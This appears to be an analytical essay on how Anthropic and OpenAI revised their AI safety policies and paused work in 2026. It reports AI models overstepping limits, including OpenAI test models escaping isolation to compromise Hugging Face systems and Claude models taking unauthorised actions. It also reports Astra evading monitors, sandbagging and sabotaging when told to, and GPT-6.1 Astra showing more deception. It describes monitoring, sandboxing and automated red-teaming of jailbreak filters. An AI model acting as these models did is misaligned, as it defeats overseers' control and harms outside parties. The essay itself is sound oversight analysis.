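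A LessWrong user called aysja argued that many people had relied on the promise, including when they chose their careers. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in this but was surprised to have seen few specifics about who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him in 2022 to worry less because the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Later, he said, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead, and "that too has caved". The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

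The philosopher Robert Long suggested that the promise might not follow strictly from Anthropic's official position but was "a strong impression they gave off and benefited from". Habryka thought this was too generous because the written evidence was so clear. He agreed that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, but said that its employees had often dismissed or insulted people who pointed this out.

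Anthropic did not break the rules of version 2.2 by replacing it, since those rules let the board change the policy and Anthropic had not concluded that any model required a pause. But it did break a promise in the ordinary sense, because it published a commitment, let its staff defend that commitment as a reason to trust the company, and withdrew it when the drawbacks of keeping it began to look real.

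Anthropic did at least withdraw the promise openly. Karnofsky objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could revise its commitments whenever it liked, since this revision had taken about a year of effort. Mowshowitz, who believed that Anthropic had broken its promises, thanked it for announcing the change in advance, which he considered more honest than quietly changing the policy just before a release. But he thought the experiment in voluntary self-government was over and that only "statements of intent" remained. He wrote that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant cost.

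### Would keeping the promise have reduced risk?

Habryka believed that Anthropic broke its promise and was right to do so. He called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said that Anthropic should never have published it. He wanted the company to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but thought that stopping because of the policy would look like self-sabotage, because it would seem that Anthropic's own promise had forced it out of the race and that it now wanted to hold everyone else back.

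The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, defended Anthropic more strongly. He wrote that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have been first steps towards an international agreement. He no longer thought such an agreement plausible, and believed that racing now gave most living people the best chance of a good outcome. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, endorsed davidad's point about voluntary slowdowns. He said that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like and was trying to work out which firm commitments would have the most effect. Habryka replied that a company cannot find this out by making firm commitments and then replacing them, because they are then no longer firm.

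Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, began with a negative view of the change and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options:

- Keep the promise and actually pause when safeguards were late. Anthropic would then fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- Keep the promise but use the exception for careless competitors to go ahead. This would give Anthropic a reason to argue that it was adding little risk, even when it was adding a lot.
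- Drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures, as Anthropic did.

They preferred the third option because they thought being honest about constraints was better than retaining a promise that the company would not follow. They expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they worried about this less than others did. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, and the promise had been conditional on competitors since 2024. They valued the new Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding safety goals, although Anthropic would still largely assess its own work.

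Karnofsky had considered a version of the second option, in which Anthropic would keep the old policy until it had to invoke the exception. He thought staff could not plan around two incompatible sets of goals. He also doubted that invoking the exception would cause the public alarm some people imagined. He expected nobody to react, and he expected other developers to learn that they could scrap such commitments as soon as the commitments became inconvenient.

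Anthropic could also have removed the requirements it considered unreachable and still promised to pause if it failed to meet the ones it kept. GovAI observed that version 3.0 leaves it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even then. The difficulty of stopping state attackers explains why the company dropped its promise to pause over that particular defence, but not why a failure to maintain ordinary ASL-3 protections should no longer stop training. Karnofsky argued more broadly that any rigid commitment can force a company to act unwisely when circumstances change. But his own account of the jailbreak filters suggests that a strict requirement works well when a company can meet it.

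GovAI proposed several other promises that Anthropic could have made alone with fairly little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level of capability.

The effect on other companies could matter more than the effect on Anthropic. Eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks since 2023, many modelled on Anthropic's. GovAI feared that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency, and Mowshowitz thought it would embolden people who wanted to move ahead regardless. Karnofsky replied that no leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. He thought a developer with little interest in safety would drop the promise as soon as it became a burden, so he saw little harm in admitting this early. He hoped other companies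 would copy the new version and feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's reports.

Whether the old promise would have reduced risk therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic would have kept it. Karnofsky, who knew Anthropic's thinking well, said that no leading company would have kept such a promise. If he was right, removing it prevented few pauses, and the main losses were the pressure it put on research and the trust people had placed in it. If he was wrong, the outcome would have depended on how rivals and governments responded to a pause, which nobody had tested.

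### Amendments from April to July 2026

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when the policy did not require a pause. The new sentence does not commit Anthropic to pausing under any condition. Anthropic explained on its policy updates page that it had always been free to pause and was only stating this more clearly.

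In version 3.2, on 29 April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, on 26 May, it rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. This requires more of the model than the earlier wording, "significantly help". But the threshold now covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, not only far worse ones as before.

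The threshold for AI research proved the hardest to define. In version 3.1, Anthropic wrote that a model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress the company would expect without AI's help. In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less.

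On 8 July, version 3.4 narrowed the definition again by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Suppose that rate was ninefold a year, but without AI's help growth would now have slowed to threefold. If AI keeps growth at ninefold, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be, because two years of threefold growth make ninefold. That could have counted as a crossing under version 3.1, but it does not under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that growth at a steady rate might just continue.

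That is a reasonable distinction, but it affects when Anthropic must delay a model. Both of its remaining promises to delay apply only above this threshold, as does the requirement for an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. Under the new definition, AI could do much of the work that keeps progress going at Anthropic without triggering any of these obligations.

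## Since February 2026: public goals and risk reports in place of requirements

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with two kinds of public document. It lists safety work it intends to finish by certain dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and assesses how dangerous its models are in its Risk Reports. It does not have to stop training if it misses a goal or finds that the risk is high. The first nine months give some indication of how much safety work the company does without that requirement.

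### How a Roadmap goal works

Each goal has a target date and describes the intended result. For many goals, Anthropic's *Previous goals* also shows how confident the company was that it would succeed. Anthropic publicly grades its own results and archives the old wording, so readers can see what changed. It is free to alter or drop a goal, and says only that it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute".

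Karnofsky expected the pressure to meet the new goals to come from embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews. He accepted that this was weaker than the threat of having to stop training, but thought more specific and realistic goals might make up for it. He thought the old policy's force had come mostly from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders publicly backed a goal. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's new "public goals" were not commitments, though he thought the commitments they replaced had not been real ones either.

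Anthropic set eight goals in February 2026. The table gives their state after the Roadmap update of 19 October.

| Goal | Original target | State |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed, with two projects announced on 2 April; one project's first deadline later moved by four and a half months |
| Study how long to keep customers' data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
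| Publish ambitious policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Check training and models against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, partly met, then dropped on 19 October |
| Build an automated red-teaming system better than the bug bounties | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks by users | 1 January 2027 | Open |
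| Record and analyse all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added in October |

Of the four completed goals, three amounted to choosing projects or writing documents. Only the red-teaming goal called for a research result.

The data study led to what Anthropic called a major project to change how long it keeps data for certain future models. But Anthropic declined to set a public deadline for the project because it felt "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". If that is right, some safety work will get done without a threatened pause or a public goal. But without a public deadline, outsiders have no date by which to judge the work.

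### The automated red-teaming goal

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already ran bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks. In February it set a goal of building an internal red-teaming method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. It had a technical approach in mind but only "moderate confidence", since progress on a research problem is hard to predict. To meet the goal, it had to write a report showing that its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties.

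Anthropic finished almost three months early. It compared its automated system with bounties that had run against its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. Both used the same eight questions against the same three generations of filters, which allowed 24 comparisons. The system beat the best submission from any participant in 23 of them and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

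The comparison was demanding because the system had to match the best human submission on each question. The 24 results are not independent, since a method that works on one question may well work on another, but such a lopsided score is unlikely to be luck.

The main weakness is that Anthropic wrote the test, ran the comparison and declared that it had passed. It did not explain how it decided which of two results was better, but promised a fuller account later. The February goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones. Bounty participants are also not the strongest attackers. Experts working outside an earlier bounty found a universal jailbreak that all of its participants missed, and Anthropic's longer-term aim was to stay ahead of large state-sponsored teams.

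So Anthropic did produce safety research without a threat to stop training, but it is less clear that the public goal was the reason. A fast automated attacker saves a company months of waiting for bounty results, and building one does not drive away customers or delay a release. The original jailbreak filters did drive away some customers, so getting a company to adopt them was much harder.

### The "moonshot" security projects

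The moonshots are the Roadmap's closest equivalent to the defences against states that the old policy would have required. In April, Anthropic chose two. The first was a small trial of working under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical controls, to find out how much this would slow its staff down. The second was "provable inference", a way of checking that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which could expose an intruder who had secretly altered the model.

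Anthropic passed over two candidate measures that directly concerned the employees it had excluded from its security standard in May 2025. One was continuous vetting of people in high-risk jobs. The other was a system in which even its own researchers would use models only through a controlled interface, without handling the weights.

On 5 May, Anthropic postponed the deadline for the first phase of the security trial from 15 May to 30 September. This phase required only an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. Anthropic wanted to put the resources into its long list of ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It added that, after its first discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

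By October it was more hopeful. It had made the inventory, built prototype environments to measure the lost productivity, and begun putting some of the controls into production. It planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future, a narrower aim than isolating all its research. It had given little attention to the physical controls.

Anthropic also had a working prototype of the second project, and had begun signing all the text passing between models and users inside the company. The signing had caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic renamed the project "inference verification" because it had decided it could get high assurance without proof. That may be sensible engineering, but the project was meant to guard against very sophisticated attackers, who are the most likely to defeat a check that falls short of proof, and Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders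 to judge how strong the check is.

A delay of a few months matters little for exploratory work, and Anthropic gave a plausible reason for it. More importantly, no goal on the Roadmap requires Anthropic to be able to keep out state attackers by any date. Even the ordinary improvements are not due until July 2027, although Anthropic thinks its models could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. For AI research, the old policy would have required defences against states by then.

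### The alignment goal

Anthropic's one alignment goal was named after Claude's Constitution, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. By 1 October 2026, the company intended to do three main things: check a representative sample of its training data and rewards against the Constitution, use interpretability in its assessments of new models, and "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the models were safe. Researchers can red-team such arguments by deliberately training a misaligned model and seeing whether the company's tests expose it.

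Anthropic dropped the goal on 19 October. It reported that all its recent system cards now included interpretability evidence. It said it had run the check on training data, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It said it had also red-teamed its arguments, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It set no new alignment goal, saying it wanted more time to think about which goals would be most effective. It kept only a promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

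Ending a check that adds nothing can be reasonable. But Anthropic had designed this one to look for egregious conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result is weak evidence about subtler problems.

The shortfall in red-teaming is more worrying, because the work was achievable and Anthropic did not explain why it fell short. In February, Anthropic had high confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that did not involve interpretability, and only moderate confidence in the parts that did. It then delivered the interpretability work but not all of the red-teaming. Its archive lists the goal as "retired", and the shortfall appears only in the middle of the explanation.

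Incidents may have put more pressure on Anthropic than the deadline did. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. By the end of August, Anthropic had published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which described changes the company had made in the previous month.

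### Risk Reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest of its internal ones. For each threat, the company estimates the risk that remains with its safeguards in place and must argue that the benefits justify it. It must also list any goals it missed and any changes to the Roadmap, so the next report should cover the dropped alignment goal. At least 200 employees receive the full text, which makes it harder for the company to mislead the public through redactions.

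The second report came out on 14 August 2026 and ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on its security content published the next day, notes that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. These filters were Karnofsky's main example of the old policy's success. The gap must have opened by September 2025, when the promise to pause was still in force, so the stricter policy had not prevented it.

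Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other embarrassing disclosures by Anthropic, including a production training run in which it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A company concerned only with looking safe would be unlikely to volunteer these, which supports Karnofsky's prediction that honesty would be easier once an admission no longer triggered a pause.

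Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a layered case about misalignment, arguing that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent much of the harm from lesser kinds. Parts of this case are weak. If a model were misaligned throughout, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

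METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

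Safety that depends on limited capabilities will disappear as Anthropic improves its models. If METR is right, the company will soon need much better evidence about alignment, the area in which it now has no goal with a target date.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

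Anthropic does not appear to have published a detailed reply. It had, however, announced that it would give embedded independent evaluators deeper access, and the day before METR's review came out it set a goal of proposing, by 15 December, how governments could support such access. A week later, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported a broader defence by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that removing the unilateral commitments was necessary for flexibility, and pointed to safety measures that had cost the company a lot commercially, including its biological safeguards. He attributed those safeguards to worrying trial results and to attempted misuse that the company had blocked. On his account, evidence of danger can keep expensive safeguards in place without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic has also kept its promise to maintain those safeguards.

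METR got much more access for its next review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

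Outside reviewers can embarrass Anthropic and sometimes get it to correct a report, as METR expected after reviewing the first one in May, but they cannot require anything more. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether development goes ahead, but a finding that safeguards are inadequate no longer has to stop some work, as it was supposed to under the old policy.

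### Achievable goals and necessary ones

Karnofsky defends the Roadmap by arguing that people work harder towards a target they can reach. Anthropic had based its old requirements on what would make the risk low, without establishing whether anyone could meet them in time. For the Roadmap, it asked the people who would do the work whether each goal was feasible, and considered in what circumstances it might regret the commitment. The security projects give his argument some support. Anthropic promised ASL-4 safeguards for more than two years without ever clearly defining them. But within eight months of setting a modest first step, it had prototypes of isolated working environments and was putting some of the controls into use.

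The objection is that a company choosing goals it can reach may leave out the ones safety depends on. Anthropic justifies its long list of small security improvements by saying that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link". By the same logic, a company can complete every item on an achievable list and still be exposed to a state attacker, or to a model with hidden aims, if the list contains no adequate defence against them. Completing the list may even make the company look better prepared than it is.

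Anthropic has a partial answer, because its policy still sets out what it thinks the whole industry would need to do. Each Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic's models have crossed the thresholds in those recommendations and whether the company meets the matching standards. Readers can therefore compare the company's plans with what it considers necessary. But this comparison does not itself close any gap between them, and Anthropic dropped its alignment goal in the same week that METR found its evidence on alignment inadequate.

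The two kinds of goal are easier to reconcile in security than in alignment. A company can divide protection against state attackers into stages and set a date for each. Nobody knows all the stages that lead to a well-understood model, but Anthropic could have promised a certain number of red-teaming exercises and asked an outsider to judge them. That promise would have been achievable, and METR's review suggests that something like it was necessary.

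Two of the open goals are due on 1 January 2027. The more demanding one, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", is to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage or misbehaviour by staff and models. Anthropic has acknowledged that Roadmap work can require sacrifices from several departments and conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Closely monitoring its own researchers is likely to do both, so this goal is a better test than the red-teaming system of whether a public deadline can make a company do inconvenient work.

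## August to December 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic pause some work

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training and held back models because their safeguards were not good enough. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still included a promise to pause, whereas Anthropic had removed its own promise in February. Both companies had just learned that their models had attacked real computer systems during tests, which gave them a reason to stop whatever their policies required. A pause by OpenAI alone would have been good evidence that written promises work.

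The table lists the pauses. Several involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

| Company | What it stopped or held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August |
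| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused at the end of August |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September; a successor came out in November |
| Anthropic | Its next frontier model | At least six weeks, announced on 30 November |

### The Hugging Face incident

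In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards to measure everything they could do. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from that October.

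OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the models its staff used and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, OpenAI already had a working defence but did not use it during the test, so the failure had little to do with unfinished research.

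The incident also makes OpenAI's decision about GPT-5.3-Codex look worse. In February, the company read its framework narrowly, which left it without a deadline for building a monitor that could intervene while a model was working. A stricter reading would have given OpenAI a reason to finish such a monitor months earlier. It might not have prevented the break-in, though, because the safeguards were for "large-scale internal deployment" and a safety test arguably doesn't count as that.

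### Astra and the August slowdown

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring.

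On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Those rules required isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

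OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some training and testing of Astra met the new rules and continued, but a "significant number" of jobs were still waiting. Safety and alignment research had priority for the new environments. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check how the model behaved. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

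The Hugging Face incident is enough to explain the two-week pause, and OpenAI itself gave it as the reason. The framework more plausibly explains the extra restrictions on Astra. OpenAI already required monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, but on 7 August it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools, citing the model's possible Critical rating. It applied its strictest security rules to Astra for the same reason, although it also applied them to all other cybersecurity work. Even without the framework, OpenAI would probably have tightened its controls on a more capable hacking model after such a break-in, though perhaps not within a day of the finding.

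Explaining the slowdown on X, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities were outpacing safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. OpenAI later reported that the finished model was its best aligned so far.

### What OpenAI built during the pause

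The main product of the slowdown was a new monitoring system. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) it writes. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which search the model's actions and written reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

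This was a real improvement on February, when OpenAI had reviewed its models' internal activity only after the fact. But up to an hour could still pass before anybody stopped the model, and a model that was good at hacking could do a lot in that time. So OpenAI also had to make its isolated environments harder to escape. It redesigned its networks so that a model that compromised one job or service would not automatically gain access to the internet or other internal systems. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back standing permissions, and began building automated attacks with its own models to test the new boundaries continuously.

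OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitored. If the company spent $100 million on running models in training and tests, it would pay another $20 million to monitor them. Anthropic's first practical jailbreak filters had a similar overhead before the company greatly reduced it, but the two systems do different jobs, so OpenAI's overhead may not fall as far. A company under no pressure would be slow to devote a sixth of its computing budget to monitoring, but OpenAI did so within weeks of an embarrassing incident.

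OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. On a set of jailbreaks designed to get help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI then tested the models on a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave each model extremely hard hacking exercises and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether the model would attack those instead of doing the exercise. In the trials that simulated the original test, Sol attacked the targets 56% of the time when running without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, while Astra never did.

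That is an impressive difference, but OpenAI wrote the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and it had focused on training Astra to respect security restrictions. A model could pass such a test and still misbehave in a less familiar situation. The pause also accounts for only part of these gains, because OpenAI described Astra's alignment as the result of several long-running projects, some of which concerned the earliest stage of training. The monitoring and the isolated environments resulted more clearly from the slowdown. Most of that work was engineering that applied known methods more widely.

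OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it stressed that the model had evaded monitors mainly when told to. OpenAI still concluded that it would need ways to audit a model that do not depend on reading its reasoning.

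In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If a model is better at avoiding monitors, fewer flags are weaker evidence that it is behaving well.

### A Critical standard that did not exist

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It had not specified them then, and appears not to have done so by the time of the Astra finding sixteen months later. The framework's appendix of possible safeguards covers only the High level. On 18 August, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, the company said it would "evolve" the framework to cover both training and release and to suit more capable models.

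OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI announced at the same time as the rating that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

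Whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule depends partly on when the rule began to apply. Unlike Anthropic's 2024 rule for cases of doubt, OpenAI's rule required a halt only once a model had reached Critical. A model that OpenAI forecast to reach that level also needed extra safeguards during development. In August, then, OpenAI had to add protections but could argue that it did not yet have to halt. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had added many protections and had already restarted its largest training run, on 28 August.

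OpenAI listed stricter controls, stopped the work that fell short of them and resumed each part as it complied. On a generous reading, this is what the rule was meant to achieve. OpenAI also explained that the safeguards had to cover both attackers using the model and harmful actions the model takes on its own. But it did not publish a standard that the safeguards could fail, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. It decided what a Critical model required while it was preparing to sell one, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have set a stricter standard a year earlier, when it had no finished model waiting. Anthropic had lowered a written requirement before releasing Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did not, but it had no detailed one for Critical models.

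OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. It would have needed some of that time for testing anyway. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including fixing security flaws. These restrictions allowed OpenAI to release the model sooner than it could have if every customer had received its full abilities.

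### The shelved model and the unfinished rewrite

Reuters (2026) reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had given up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

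Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than the August slowdown, because the model had not harmed any outside company and OpenAI acted on its own test results. The reports do not say whether the Preparedness Framework required the decision. Stopping was also easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a company with nothing else to sell, since GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests.

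On the day the shelving became public, OpenAI also set out a possible replacement for its old training rules in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. It said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

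Such a rule would apply earlier than the 2025 framework does. OpenAI would have to make a safety case before every major run, even if it did not expect the model to reach Critical. That would have helped with the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI had underestimated the dangerous model. But a company that writes, judges and approves its own safety cases could accept a weak one, just as it can now accept weak safeguards.

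In November, OpenAI described its protections at each stage from research to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI does not appear to have published a finished rewrite of the Preparedness Framework by early December. Until it does, outsiders have no clear way of knowing whether OpenAI means to keep old provisions such as the duty to halt at Critical and the clause about competitors.

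### Anthropic pauses without a promise

Anthropic, by contrast, said on 14 August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its new Risk Report. Just over two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training after Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. The statements are compatible because the first concerned the danger from advancing capabilities, while the pauses were a response to specific incidents. But some of the pauses had probably begun by 14 August, which readers would not have guessed from that day's statement.

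Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported on 1 September that Anthropic had stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models and had briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it had also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which unreleased models practise tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring tools.

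Anthropic said it wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments that are supposed to contain a model. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave safeguard and security tasks to some of the researchers who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

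Those criteria worked like a small-scale promise to pause, because a product team had to finish the security work before returning to its own. Anthropic had dropped this kind of condition for the company as a whole, but it was willing to impose one on its teams when the tasks were definite and could be finished within weeks.

Anthropic's policy did not require these pauses, because its remaining promises to delay covered only models above its threshold for AI research. OpenAI still had a promise that looked binding, yet the two companies responded in much the same way at about the same time. Both stopped risky reinforcement learning for a few weeks and built monitoring and stronger isolation. This suggests that they were responding mostly to the incidents and that their policies had relatively little effect. The comparison is rough, since there are only two companies and each could see what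 the other was doing. OpenAI had announced its slowdown weeks before Anthropic disclosed its pause.

### Doubts among the staff

By November, some people inside both companies thought such measures were not enough. On 24 November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found these stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

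Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would do less to protect against a model that acts on its own. The Hugging Face incident involved an unreleased model, as did some of Anthropic's incidents. An internal model can also help build its successor, so a company could stop releasing models and still move quickly towards more dangerous ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

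The report relies on employees' accounts and does not establish how many hold each view. It still casts some doubt on both companies' public position that their safeguards are keeping up, because these employees know more about the unreleased models than any outsider, and many have a financial interest in releasing them.

### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

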